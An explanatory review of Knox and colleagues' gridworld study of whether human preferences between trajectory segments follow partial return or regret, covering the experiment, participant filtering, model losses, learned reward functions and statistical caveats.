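# Knox and colleagues' study of human preferences between trajectories in a delivery gridworld

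## The delivery task and how the preferences were collected

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by giving it a number, called the reward, after each move. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. The agent learns to maximize its total reward, so the reward function defines what counts as doing well. Writing one by hand is error-prone. In *A New Model of Human Preferences for Learning Reward Functions*, Hatgis-Kessell gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for the dust it collects and may dump dust on the floor to pick it up again.

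A popular alternative is to learn the reward function from people. A researcher shows someone two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and asks which is better. After many such comparisons, an algorithm searches for the reward function that best explains the answers. This is a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI and other developers have used to fine-tune language models.

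The algorithm's only input is a list of choices between segments. To turn these choices into a number for each move, it needs a preference model, a formula that gives the probability that a person prefers one segment to another. Every such formula rests on an assumption about what people look at when they choose. In nearly all the influential work up to 2022, researchers assumed that people go by the reward collected within the segment. That year, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed that people go instead by how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour, and ran an experiment to see which assumption fits better.

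Such a test requires people whose reward function the researchers already know, so Knox and colleagues made up a small driving game, taught its payoffs to paid participants and recorded their choices. The payoffs are the ground-truth reward, which the researchers hide from the learning algorithm and use afterwards to score what it has learned.

### Partial return and regret

The return is the total of all rewards from some point until the end of the episode (one run of the game). The partial return covers only the moves inside a segment. The value of a state, which in this game means a position of the van, is the most total reward still attainable from there, supposing that every later move is the best one available. The regret of a segment is the amount by which its moves reduce the best total that was attainable from its start. In a game without chance, this works out as:

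regret = value of start state − (partial return + value of end state)

The sum in brackets is the reward from the segment's moves plus the highest total reward attainable afterward. If every move was optimal, this sum equals the value of the start state and the regret is zero. Any suboptimal move makes the regret positive.

A van is on plain road, five moves from a destination worth 50, and each ordinary move subtracts 1 from the total. The best total from there is 46, from four ordinary moves and then the 50. If the van drives three cells towards the destination, its partial return is −3 and its new position has a value of 49, so the regret is 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0. If it drives three cells the other way, the partial return is again −3, but the new position is eight moves from the destination and has a value of 43. The regret is then 46 − (−3 + 43) = 6, for the three wasted moves and the three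 it takes to undo them. Someone who judges by regret therefore has a reason to prefer the first segment, while someone who judges by partial return has no reason to choose between the two.

The two measures can also rank the same pair of trajectories in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. The other avoids a likely crash but gets scraped, and so loses some reward. The first car has the higher partial return, but the second has the lower regret, because the first has lost nearly all its chance of future reward.

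There is one case in which the choice of measure makes no difference. If both segments start from the same position and both run to the end of the episode, the start values cancel, nothing remains to be earned, and regret ranks the two exactly as partial return does. Disagreement can arise only from where a segment began and what it leaves for later. (Where chance plays a part, the formula needs a correction, so that buying a lottery ticket does not count as a good decision merely because the ticket won. The delivery game involves no chance.)

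### The delivery game

The game takes place on a ten-by-ten grid. The player moves a yellow delivery van one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and each move gives a negative or positive reward.

| What the van meets | Effect |
|---|---|
| Destination | +50, and the episode ends |
| Sheep | −50, and the episode ends |
| White road | −1 |
| Brick road | −2 |
| Coin | +1, added to the cost of the road |
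| Roadblock | −1, added to the cost of the road |
| House or edge of the map | The van stays where it is and pays the road cost of its current cell |

Coins stay in place after the van drives over them. Each coin at most cancels the penalty for the white road beneath it, so a van that shuttles between coins forever gains nothing. From every position on the map, the route with the best total reaches the destination.

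Knox and colleagues wanted a game in which bad behaviour is easy to spot and the best behaviour is hard to find, a mixture they regard as typical of many common tasks. Hitting a sheep is an obvious mistake, and doubling back obviously wastes money. Finding the best route is more work, since the player may have to weigh a shortcut over brick against a longer way round on white road, or decide whether a roadblock is worth its price.

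The lack of obvious best moves also makes the test harder for the group's own proposal. The regret model assumes that people can tell a segment of best moves from one that falls short, and Hatgis-Kessell writes that the group violated this assumption on purpose. Still, the map is small and has a single destination, so participants may need only a rough sense of whether the van is getting closer to it. People would find it much harder to judge by regret in tasks where nobody can see what a position is worth.

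### What a participant did

A session had three parts: teaching, choosing and a survey.

The instructions avoided the field's technical terms, presenting rewards as US dollars and the goal as maximising the vehicle's financial outcome. Between screens of instructions, participants drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules. They finished with two episodes on the real map. Knox and colleagues wanted this training to teach participants the rules and payoffs and give them a sense of how desirable different kinds of driving are.

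Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments in random order, with the two paths in each pair shown side by side. In one pair, the left van doubles back and then hits a sheep, while the right van runs into a roadblock. Participants could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell", using the mouse or the arrow keys. Knox and colleagues counted "same" as half a preference for each segment and left out the "can't tell" answers.

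The survey had seven questions to test whether participants understood the game, such as what happens when the van runs into a sheep or a house, and whether driving on brick is ever a good choice.

Knox and colleagues paid participants $5 so that someone who took the median time from a pilot study would earn $15 an hour, which implies a session of about twenty minutes. That time also had to cover the instructions, practice games and survey, so participants can have spent only seconds on most pairs. Their answers are probably quick impressions, and few people can have added up a total for each path.

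### How the researchers chose the pairs

In the first and larger of two rounds of data collection, Knox and colleagues built every possible three-move segment in the game and paired each with every other. This gave nearly 30 million pairs, so they needed a way to pick out the informative ones.

They did it with a chart. The vertical axis shows how far the two segments differ in partial return. The horizontal axis shows how far they differ in their change in state value, meaning the value of the end state minus the value of the start state. A rearrangement of the regret formula explains the choice of axes. For two segments A and B:

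regret of B − regret of A = (A's change in state value − B's change in state value) + (A's partial return − B's partial return)

Comparing segments by regret thus means adding the two coordinates, while comparing them by partial return uses only the vertical one. Suppose segment A brought in one dollar less than segment B but raised the value of the van's position by three dollars more. B is then better by one dollar under partial return, but A is better by two dollars under regret. The two models predict opposite choices for such pairs, which fill a region of the chart.

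Knox and colleagues selected a set of points on the chart, deliberately taking many from this region, and discarded every pair that did not fall at one of those points. At each point they grouped the remaining pairs by whether the segments ended the episode and whether they shared a starting or finishing position. They drew up to 20 pairs at random from each of four groups and gave every participant a random selection from the resulting pool. They collected preferences until each group had roughly 20 labelled pairs. In a second round, they added other kinds of pairs to help the partial return model learn a reward function.

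Including pairs on which the two models make different predictions is a sensible way to tell the models apart, because a choice that both predict does little to separate them. However, it means the pairs are not a representative sample of what a van might do on the map. If one model predicts the recorded choices better than the other, the size of its lead partly reflects how many of these pairs Knox and colleagues included, and the lead could well be smaller on randomly drawn pairs.

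### Who took part, and who was left

Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They accepted only workers located in the United States who had finished 100 or more earlier tasks and whose approval rating was 99% or higher. Each participant received $5. Knox and colleagues report a total cost of $2,145, or $15 for each of the 143 participants, and do not explain why this is more than the $5 fee. Since the fee did not depend on the answers, participants had no financial stake in the van's earnings and had to adopt the game's payoffs because the instructions asked them to.

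Knox and colleagues kept the data from 50 of the 143 participants. They removed 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on the survey testing their understanding of the task. They removed another 35 who had at least once preferred a segment in which the van hits a sheep to one in which it does not, which the researchers took as a sign of misunderstanding or inattention.

The study needed some filter of this kind because its design depends on participants choosing by the reward function that the researchers taught them. A participant who thinks the aim is to collect sheep is using a different one. But the filter removed 65% of the participants, so those who remained may differ from the original group in other ways.

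The sheep rule seems to favor neither model. A collision costs 50 dollars within the segment, so the segment scores very badly on both partial return and regret. The rule is strict, since one slip in 40 or 50 answers was enough for removal, but two in five of those who had passed the survey broke it. Careless or mistaken answers must have been common, and the 50 people who stayed presumably gave some too, on pairs where a mistake is less obvious.

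The survey is less clearly neutral. Two of its seven questions ask whether running into a roadblock, or entering the brick area, is ever a good choice. The right answer to both is yes, in certain circumstances. To see this, a person has to recognize that a loss now can lead to a better outcome later, which regret takes into account and partial return does not. Someone who judged paths only by their immediate losses would tend to miss both questions. That person could still pass with 5 points, since the threshold was 4.5, but could lose no more than half a point on the other questions. The survey may therefore have removed some of the participants whose choices partial return would have described best. The published counts are not enough to tell whether this happened or how strong the effect was. Knox and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at a histogram of the scores, as a compromise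 between requiring good comprehension and keeping enough data.

Knox and colleagues gathered no demographic information, so no one can check how the 50 compare with the 93 in age, education or experience with games. They acknowledge that they cannot assess how representative their participants are of any population. The safest description of the sample is 50 American online workers who learned an unfamiliar game quickly and paid attention throughout.

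Because of an error, participants never saw the consent form that the university's ethics board had approved. Knox and colleagues reported this to the board, which allowed them to use the data.

The final dataset holds 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs, so many pairs received more than one answer. This is about 36 answers per person rather than the intended 40, probably because "can't tell" answers were discarded. Knox and colleagues attribute 1,437 pairs to the first round and 311 to the second, which adds up to 1,748 rather than 1,812. This smaller discrepancy has no obvious explanation.

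### The question and the practice screens

The text of the 2022 paper does not give the wording of the question participants answered or list the figures they saw while practising. Both matter because the wording of a question can direct people's attention to the money a path brings in or to the quality of the driving, and a practice screen can lead them to think in terms of one or the other.

The best evidence comes from a later study by members of the same group. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a paper last revised in April 2026, write that in one of their experiments they taught participants and built the datasets by the same procedure as in 2022. Everyone in that experiment answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" While they practised, the screen showed them four amounts:

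- the score, which is the partial return
- the best possible score from the start, which is the value of the start state
- the best possible score given the moves so far, which is the partial return plus the value of the current state
- the "opportunity cost", which is the difference between the two best possible scores, and so is the regret

The instructions explained the opportunity cost as the least amount of money lost by taking one's own route instead of the best one. These participants had therefore been introduced to regret, called "opportunity cost" and given in dollars, before they made any choices. The comparison group in that experiment saw such figures only while practising, not while choosing.

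Other signs suggest that the 2022 study used the same set-up. Knox's slides for a talk on that study, *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, illustrate the method with the question "Which shows better behavior?" In an earlier version of the follow-up by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), the comparison group has 50 people, as in 2022, and the recruitment rules, fee and consent-form mishap are also the same. The two groups may overlap or even be identical, although neither paper states this.

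However, "the same procedure" evidently allowed some differences. The comparison group supplied 1,793 pairs rather than 1,812. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also report that no two participants saw the same pair, whereas in the 2022 study the number of preferences is well above the number of different pairs.

So the 2022 participants probably answered "Which shows better behavior?" and saw their opportunity cost during practice, but the written accounts do not confirm this. The group has published a video of the full 2022 session and the interface code, either of which could show whether this is true.

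If the participants did see all this, it could have tilted their choices towards regret. "Better behavior" sounds like a request to judge the driving, and regret measures how well someone drove. The practice screens would have reinforced that reading. But they also showed the score, and the instructions made money the goal, so participants would have seen partial return as well. Even then, the experiment would show how people choose after brief training in both measures, not how they choose without it. Knox and colleagues themselves wrote that they were confident that training and the interface can influence people's preferences. For most of the later experiments, the group changed the standard question to "Which path do you prefer?" to reduce the wording's influence on the answers.

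## Which model better predicted the choices

Knox and colleagues used one formula for the probability of a choice in both of their models and changed only the quantity that goes into it:

- Partial return model: P(A over B) = logistic(partial return of A − partial return of B)
- Regret model: P(A over B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number x into a probability. Zero becomes 0.5, large positive numbers come close to 1, and large negative numbers close to 0. The regret model reverses the order of the segments because more regret makes a segment less likely to be preferred. Economists and psychologists have long used this formula, called the Luce-Shepard choice rule, to model choices.

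Each model has a scaling factor that multiplies all the rewards, to reflect how much a dollar matters to people. Doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged but makes the predicted probabilities more extreme. If one option has a $5 advantage, the predicted probability of choosing it is 0.99 at a scale of 1 and 0.84 at a scale of 1/3. Knox and colleagues fitted the scale separately for each model, so neither would predict worse merely because the dollar was too large or too small a unit. They fitted nothing else. Both models used the game's true payoffs at this stage, rather than a learned reward function.

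### A worked example

A van stands on white road, ten moves from the destination, with no coins nearby. Its position has a value of 41, because the first nine moves earn −1 each and the tenth, which reaches the destination, earns 50.

Segment A takes three moves towards the destination but crosses one avoidable brick cell. Its partial return is −4 and its end position has a value of 44, so its regret is 41 − (−4 + 44) = 1. Segment B takes three moves away from the destination, all on white road. Its partial return is −3 and its end position has a value of 38, so its regret is 41 − (−3 + 38) = 6.

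With an illustrative scale of 1/3, the partial return model gives a probability of about 0.42 that a person prefers A, since A earned a dollar less. The regret model gives about 0.84.

Cross-entropy loss measures how well these predictions match people's choices. For each choice, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. If a participant picks A, the loss is 0.87 for partial return and 0.17 for regret. If the participant picks B, it is 0.54 for partial return and 1.84 for regret. The regret model's prediction is more confident on this pair, and its average loss is lower only if more than about 65% of people choose A.

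An answer of "same" counts half for each segment, so its loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the model gives each segment a probability of 0.5. No model can therefore reach an average loss of zero on a dataset that contains such answers.

### Choices when partial return is held constant

Before comparing losses, Knox and colleagues ran a simpler test that needs neither the logistic formula nor a scale. They grouped pairs of segments by their difference in partial return and checked whether people's choices within a group still varied with the change in state value. The choices should not vary this way if people considered only partial return. Segments A and B would belong in the group where one segment earned a dollar less than the other. A earned less, but it raised the value of the van's position by 3, while B lowered it by 3.

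Only the groups with differences of −1 and −2 were suitable, because no other group had both more than 30 answers and a mix of pairs, with regret favouring one segment in some and the other segment in the rest. In both groups, the choices correlated with the change in state value. The Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1, was about 0.3 or higher, with p below 0.0001.

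The correlation is moderate, and it comes from pairs whose partial returns differ by only a dollar or two, where other considerations can most affect the choice. It is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside the segment, but weaker evidence for regret in particular, since anyone who simply likes to see the van get closer to the destination would produce the same pattern.

An earlier sign of this had appeared in other tasks. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point to results from Christiano and colleagues (2017), who assumed partial return when they learned reward functions from people's choices. The learned functions nevertheless contained rewards that people were only anticipating.

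The scatter plot in the 2022 paper extends the comparison to the whole dataset. It uses the same axes as the chart from which the researchers picked their pairs, with partial return on the vertical axis and change in state value on the horizontal axis. Each circle's colour shows the share of people who preferred each segment, and its area shows the number of answers.

If people followed partial return, the colours would change only from top to bottom, with an even split along the horizontal axis. If they followed regret, the even split would lie along a diagonal, where each dollar of partial return offsets a dollar of state value. The models make opposite predictions in the wedge between these two lines, where segments A and B fall, six steps to the right and one down. The correlation test checks whether the colour changes along a single horizontal line. Knox and colleagues judged by eye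 that the colours in the full plot follow the diagonal more closely.

### The losses

For the main comparison, Knox and colleagues split the 1,812 preferences into ten parts. They fitted each model on nine parts, measured its loss on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They included a more flexible model that scores each segment with three free weights:

score = w₁ × value of start + w₂ × partial return + w₃ × value of end

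The difference between two scores then goes into the logistic function. Weights of 0, 1, 0 reproduce the partial return model, and weights of −1, 1, 1 reproduce the regret model. Since the flexible model includes both, its loss is a rough estimate of the lowest loss that any fixed weighting of these quantities could achieve.

| Model | Mean loss | Share of the three-weight model's improvement over chance |
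|---|---|---|
| Uninformed (0.5 for every pair) | 0.693 | 0% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 50% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 83% |
| Three weights | 0.548 | 100% |

Regret thus predicts the choices clearly better than partial return and achieves most of the flexible model's improvement. Partial return achieves half of that improvement, which is still useful for a model that ignores everything outside the segment.

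All of these models are still poor at predicting a single answer. A loss of 0.620 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the recorded choices was 54%. The figure is 56% for regret and 58% for the three-weight model. Some of the error is unavoidable, because of the "same" answers and because two people can disagree about the same pair. The published losses do not show how much.

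Knox and colleagues also gave each model a constant chance that the participant answers at random. They took the idea from Christiano and colleagues, who had set the rate at 10%, but fitted the rate to their own data. They were surprised that adding this chance changed none of the losses to three decimal places.

A plausible explanation is that a low scale already allows for frequent errors when two segments are close. A constant error rate helps mainly when a model gives one choice a probability near 1 and the participant makes the other, for instance by choosing a collision with a sheep. The researchers had already removed everyone who chose such a collision.

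### What the three weights mean

The fitted weights averaged −0.18 for the start value, 0.34 for partial return and 0.32 for the end value. Dividing by the largest makes them easier to compare:

| | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to the choices | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

Participants gave the value of the end position almost the weight that the regret model requires. A dollar that the van could still earn counted nearly as much as a dollar it had already earned, whereas the partial return model gives future dollars no weight. But participants gave the value of the starting position only about half the required weight.

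This makes little difference when both segments start from the same place, because the start value then cancels out. For segments A and B, the fitted weights give A a probability of 0.83, almost the same as the regret model's 0.84.

The regret model and the fitted weights can favour different vans when the starting positions differ. Suppose van C starts five moves from the destination, takes one step back and then two forward, and ends four moves away. Van D starts twelve moves away and drives three moves towards the destination. Both drive on plain white road, so both have a partial return of −3, but C has a regret of 2 and D has a regret of 0. At a scale of 1/3, the regret model gives D a 0.66 probability of being preferred. With the fitted weights, C is more likely to be preferred, with a probability of 0.58. C drove worse but ended much closer to the destination, and participants seem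 to have given vans some credit for starting in a good position.

The other two weights are very close to those of regret, so the start value probably accounts for most of the remaining gap between 0.573 and 0.548. Knox and colleagues similarly interpret the weights to mean that participants considered what was attainable from the start, but less than they considered the rewards along the way and the prospects at the end.

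Another simple rule fits these numbers about as naturally. It adds the partial return to the end value and ignores the start, which corresponds to weights of 0, 1, 1. Knox and colleagues call this the expected return model and thought it plausible that people would judge this way. The fitted start weight of −0.53 lies almost halfway between this rule and regret. Knox and colleagues tried the expected return model only when learning reward functions and left it out of the loss comparison. The table of losses therefore supports regret over partial return, but it does not compare regret with its closest competitor. The weights cannot show which of those two is better either, because Knox and colleagues report only their averages, without any measure of uncertainty.

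### How far the comparison can be trusted

Since the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, the figures of 83% and 50% hold only for this dataset.

It is harder to tell whether the 0.047 difference between the two losses is due to chance, because Knox and colleagues give neither a confidence interval nor a significance test for it. Ten-fold cross-validation is not a substitute for either. It protects against overfitting, which was already unlikely with one to three fitted parameters and more than 1,600 training examples.

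An ordinary test that treated the 1,812 preferences as independent would also overstate the evidence, because they come from only 50 people, and a participant who ignored the future once would tend to do so throughout. The p-values in the correlation test have the same problem if, as seems likely, that test treated every answer as independent.

A better method would be to resample whole participants and see how often the regret model still predicts the choices better. Knox and colleagues have published the dataset, but they deleted the workers' identification codes after filtering, so nobody can now run this check unless the data contain some other label for each participant. A reversal seems unlikely because the regret model's lead is large and agrees well with the correlation test, but the exact size of the lead is much less certain.

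The researchers also computed the state values exactly, while participants had to estimate them from a map within seconds. This probably puts the regret model at a disadvantage, since adding up the rewards from three moves is far easier than finding the best route from each of two positions. The regret model might have fitted better with people's own estimates.

But the same fact allows a simpler explanation of regret's success. On plain white road, every step towards the destination raises the value of the position by 1, so a participant who only considered which van was getting closer would often give the answers that regret predicts. The comparison cannot distinguish this rule of thumb from a real judgement of how far the driving fell short of the best possible. The two would predict different choices in a task where the shortest route is a bad one.

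Marklund and Van Roy raise a related objection about people whose beliefs are wrong, not just imprecise. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back in on the right. The person will therefore prefer a segment that heads for the left edge. An algorithm that uses the true layout and assumes that preferences reflect regret will infer that the person values something at the left edge.

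Marklund and Van Roy's own model adds the partial return to what the person believes the end position is worth, with no term for the start. This makes it a version of the expected return rule that allows for mistaken beliefs, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses it in the same logistic form. They tested it only on simulated people, so there is no comparable evidence of how well it predicts real choices. In the delivery game, the comprehension survey should have removed most participants with badly mistaken beliefs about the rules. The objection is stronger for tasks that people understand less well.

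### Good decisions or good outcomes

The delivery data cannot establish that people judge the quality of the driver's decisions, although the word "regret" suggests that they do. In a game without chance, someone who looks only at how the van's prospects changed, regardless of who or what caused the change, will make the same choices as someone who judges the decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the first rule "change in expected return" and point out that the 2022 comparison treated the two rules as one.

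A better decision can lead to a worse outcome only when chance is involved. In an example that Knox and colleagues use for a proof, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that pays 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is the better decision because it is worth 0.5 on average.

| What happened | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble and won | 0 | +10.5 |
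| Took the gamble and lost | 0 | −10.5 |
| Took the safe option | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent that gambled and lost did better than the one that played safe when judged by regret, but much worse when judged by change in expected return. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either way. The delivery game involves no chance, so all 1,812 preferences are compatible with both measures. Members of the group later added chance to the game to distinguish between them.

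## How well the learned reward functions performed

The comparison of losses used the game's true payoffs, which a developer learning from people's choices does not have. Knox and colleagues therefore also tested whether each model could recover the payoffs from those choices well enough to make the van drive well.

The algorithm learns the rewards for white road, brick, a coin, a roadblock, a sheep and the destination without access to their true values. For any candidate set of rewards, the preference model gives a probability for each recorded choice, and the algorithm adjusts the rewards step by step to reduce the cross-entropy loss. Knox and colleagues ran the algorithm on the same choices with each of the two formulas.

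They then computed the best policy for the learned reward function. A policy is a rule that gives the van's move in every position. Value iteration finds the best one by repeatedly updating the value of each position from the values of its neighbours. Finally, they calculated what a van following this policy would earn under the true payoffs, averaged over all starting positions. On their scale, random driving scores 0, the best possible policy scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. (The printed formula divides by the best policy's total alone. This would not give that policy a score of exactly 1 unless random driving earned nothing, so the formula probably contains a slip.)

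The score depends only on how the van drives. A learned reward function that assigns the destination 30 instead of 50 gets the same score if it leads to the same routes.

### Why regret is harder to fit

Partial return is easy to fit because each segment reduces to six counts, such as two moves on white road and one on brick, which stay the same whatever rewards the algorithm tries. The algorithm computes a segment's partial return by multiplying each count by its corresponding reward and adding the results.

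Regret also requires the values of positions, which change with the rewards. If the algorithm lowers the penalty for brick, a shortcut over brick may become the best route, and the value of every position that leads to it goes up. An exact calculation would require solving the whole game again after each adjustment. In his slides, Knox calls this the main downside of the regret model.

Knox and colleagues avoided solving the game again for each set of rewards by using successor features, a technique André Barreto and colleagues published in 2016. For a fixed policy, the successor features of a position are the expected counts of everything the van will meet from there on. If a van is five moves from the destination and the policy drives straight there on white road, the counts are four road moves and one arrival. The policy is therefore worth 4 × (−1) + 50 = 46 under the true rewards. If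 the algorithm tries −2 for road and 30 for the destination, the same counts give 4 × (−2) + 30 = 22.

The algorithm can estimate the value of a position as the highest total reward that any policy in a stock of such policies would earn from there. The estimate is too low when the stock doesn't include the best policy for the candidate rewards. In practice, the algorithm uses a weighted average of the totals that strongly favours the highest, so that it can calculate which way to adjust the rewards.

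Knox and colleagues built a set of reward functions for the delivery map by drawing each function's six rewards at random from nine values between −50 and 50. They worked out the best policy for each function and kept the function if that policy was new. They stopped after 300 draws in a row produced no new policy, which left them with 70 reward functions.

They also removed any policy that was optimal for the true rewards, since a developer would be unlikely to have one in advance. This makes the task harder for the regret model, though perhaps not by much, because a policy that went wrong in a single cell could stay. The nine values also included all the true rewards, so some of the remaining policies may have been very close to optimal.

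### The failure on the first 1,437 preferences

Knox and colleagues first ran the test when they had only the 1,437 preferences from the first round of data collection. The regret model scored 0.999, while the partial return model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving.

Only a van that keeps driving for a very long time could score as low as −12.7. The average best total on this map is probably around $40, so that score means the van earned at least $500 less than one moving at random, while hitting a sheep costs only $50. A van that never finished would lose money without limit, so Knox and colleagues discounted each move's reward by 0.1% relative to the move before, which caps the cost of endless driving on white road at $1,000. The exact figure depends on this discount, so readers can conclude little from it except that the policy was disastrous.

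The cause is a gap in what partial return can learn from segments of equal length. Suppose the algorithm adds 2 to the reward for every move:

| | True reward | After adding 2 per move |
|---|---|---|
| White road | −1 | +1 |
| Brick road | −2 | 0 |
| Coin (added to the road) | +1 | +1 |
| Roadblock (added to the road) | −1 | −1 |
| Sheep | −50 | −48 |
| Destination | +50 | +52 |

Segments A and B from the earlier worked example had partial returns of −4 and −3, and under the new rewards they have 2 and 3. The difference is still one dollar, so the model predicts the same probability and the loss stays the same. This holds for any two segments of three moves each. But it is now best to drive around forever. Every move on white road earns a dollar, which adds up to $1,000 even with the discount, while the destination pays only $52 and ends the trip.

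More preferences of this kind would not help distinguish the two reward functions, because both fit them equally well. Which one the algorithm learns depends on arbitrary details, such as its starting values.

Under the regret model, reward functions that differ by a constant predict different preferences, because adding a constant changes which moves are mistakes. If every move on white road earned a dollar, driving away from the destination would not be a mistake, and the model would predict that participants were equally likely to prefer a van doing that or one driving towards it. Participants tended to prefer the van driving towards the destination, so the wrong rewards have a higher loss.

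Researchers knew about this insensitivity before 2022. Some had normalised the learned rewards, and it was common to force all episodes to the same length, in which case adding a constant to the reward does not change the best policy. Failure as severe as in the delivery game is therefore a danger in tasks where the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts, not wherever people use partial return.

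### The second round of data

Knox and colleagues looked at how the partial return model behaved on simulated preferences and guessed that two more kinds of pairs would help it. They collected the second round of data only for this purpose.

In the first kind of pair, only one segment ends the episode. The first round had no such pairs, so under partial return, its choices could show how one stretch of road compared with another, but not how reaching the destination or hitting a sheep compared with driving on.

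The second kind contains early-terminating segments, in which the van reaches the end on its first or second move and the remaining moves are empty. Knox and colleagues made these from existing segments by cutting off the first one or two moves and adding empty ones at the end. They fixed the reward for an empty move at 0. The algorithm can then no longer add a constant to everything, as three versions of a drive on white road to the destination illustrate:

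| Van arrives on | Partial return, true rewards | Partial return after adding 2 per real move |
|---|---|---|
| Third move | 48 | 54 |
| Second move | 49 | 53 |
| First move | 50 | 52 |

The model predicts that people will prefer the van that arrives first under the true rewards and the one that arrives last under the shifted rewards, so their choices between these segments can show whether an extra move costs money or earns it. Such pairs provide little information for the regret model when the van drives straight to the destination, since all three versions then have zero regret.

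To check which kind of pair mattered, Knox and colleagues removed only the early-terminating ones. The partial return model again scored −12.7, and the regret model again scored 0.999.

The repair relies on the researchers' assumption that the reward is 0 after the end, which the algorithm does not learn from the choices. Knox and colleagues note that this assumption may not match how people think. For example, if finishing early frees the van for another paid job, a person may value the time after the delivery at more than 0.

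### Results on all the preferences

For the main test, Knox and colleagues combined both rounds and divided the 1,812 preferences at random into equal parts. Each part was a separate training set, so more parts meant fewer preferences in each. They compared the scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on how often and by how much one model outscores the other on the same training sets.

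| Training sets | Preferences in each | Near-optimal performance | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,812 | Both models | not tested |
| 2 | 906 | Both, every time | not tested |
| 5 | about 362 | Both, every time | 0.043 |
| 10 | about 181 | Both, every time | 0.028 |
| 20 | about 91 | Regret more often | 0.007 |
| 50 | about 36 | Regret more often | 0.003 |
| 100 | about 18 | Regret more often | 0.076 |

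With about 180 preferences or more, the choice of model hardly matters on this map. Regret scored higher on 15 of the 18 training sets of this size, but both models always scored above 0.9. Regret's advantage is more useful at 91 and 36 preferences, where partial return failed to reach 0.9 more often than regret did. At 18 preferences, regret still succeeded more often, but the difference was not significant at the 0.05 level.

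The reported p-value of 0.043 for five training sets is too low. Regret did better in all five comparisons, but an exact two-sided test on five pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. The reported value matches a normal approximation, which is unreliable with so few pairs. The p-values for 20 and 50 training sets are much stronger evidence. Even so, the five tests are not independent confirmations, because they all use the same preferences from the same 50 people, split into training sets.

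Knox and colleagues also learned rewards with the expected return model, which ignores the start value and is the regret model's closest competitor. The regret model matched or beat it at every training-set size. This result partly fills the gap left by the comparison of losses, although they report no significance test for it.

### The same rewards on other maps

One reason to learn a reward function is that, unlike a policy for a single map, it should still work when the map changes. Hitting a sheep, for example, is equally bad on every map. Knox and colleagues applied the reward functions they had learned from human choices to 100 other maps with the same true payoffs.

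Knox and colleagues found no significant difference between the regret and partial return models at any of the seven training-set sizes (p > 0.2 for all). The models performed similarly with 1, 2, 10 and 100 training sets. The regret model did better with 5, 20 and 50, and with 5 and 20 the partial return model failed to reach near-optimal performance about twice as often as the regret model. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot conclude from this test that the regret model is superior.

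Low statistical power partly explains this result. Each training set contributes a single average over the 100 maps, so the test has few data points when there are few training sets. But with 20 or 50 training sets, it had as many pairs as the test on the original map, which did find a difference. So regret's advantage may depend partly on the map where people made their choices. This is the study's least favourable result for regret, and it concerns the main reason for learning rewards rather than a policy.

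### When each model's assumption is true

Knox and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated ones to test how well the models can perform under ideal conditions. They generated 100 random maps with varying sizes, layouts and payoffs. For each map, they simulated one set of choices based on partial return and another based on regret, then trained each model on the set that matched its assumption.

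Reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal performance on more maps than those learned with the partial return model at every dataset size. With 30 preferences, the counts were 83 maps for regret and 73 for partial return. They were 97 and 86 with 300 preferences, and 96 and 91 with 3,000. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 12 of 14 tests, and both exceptions had only three preferences per map.

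These datasets included early-terminating segments, so the regret model still performed better even with the repair. One plausible reason is that a choice based on regret carries information about what lies beyond the segment, while a choice based on partial return reflects only the segment's three moves. Consistent with this explanation, the two models performed about equally well in noiseless simulations with 20-move segments, and partial return was sometimes slightly better.

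Knox and colleagues also tried each model on choices that followed the other's assumption. Both did worse, but the partial return model performed better on regret-based choices than the regret model did on choices based on partial return. The regret model's performance may therefore drop more when people's choices don't fit its assumption.

### Where regret's advantage comes from

Regret could do better because it describes people more accurately, or because partial return cannot identify a constant added to the reward. The gap between −12.7 and 0.999 comes almost entirely from the second cause, since including early-terminating pairs turned failure into near-optimal driving with the same people and preference model. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how badly partial return describes people.

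The two explanations are not fully separate, however. If participants had chosen purely by partial return, their first-round choices would have contained no information about the constant, and neither the regret model nor any other method could have recovered it. The score of 0.999 is therefore indirect evidence that participants considered what lay beyond the segment, which agrees with the comparison of losses.

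The advantage on small training sets is harder to explain. Second-round pairs make up only about a fifth of the data, so a random set of 18 preferences contains three or four of them on average, and even fewer that include early-terminating segments. Some sets may contain none, which would bring back the original problem. Knox and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Their data and code are public, so someone could check whether partial return's failures are concentrated in those sets.

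A follow-up with simulated preferences also suggests that the constant matters a lot. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what an algorithm learns if it assumes that preferences follow partial return when they actually follow regret. If the algorithm can assign a separate number to every move in every position, it learns approximately the negative of each move's regret, which is 0 for the best move and less for any other. Using these numbers as rewards leads to the right policy, because a van can keep its total at 0 only by always making a best move.

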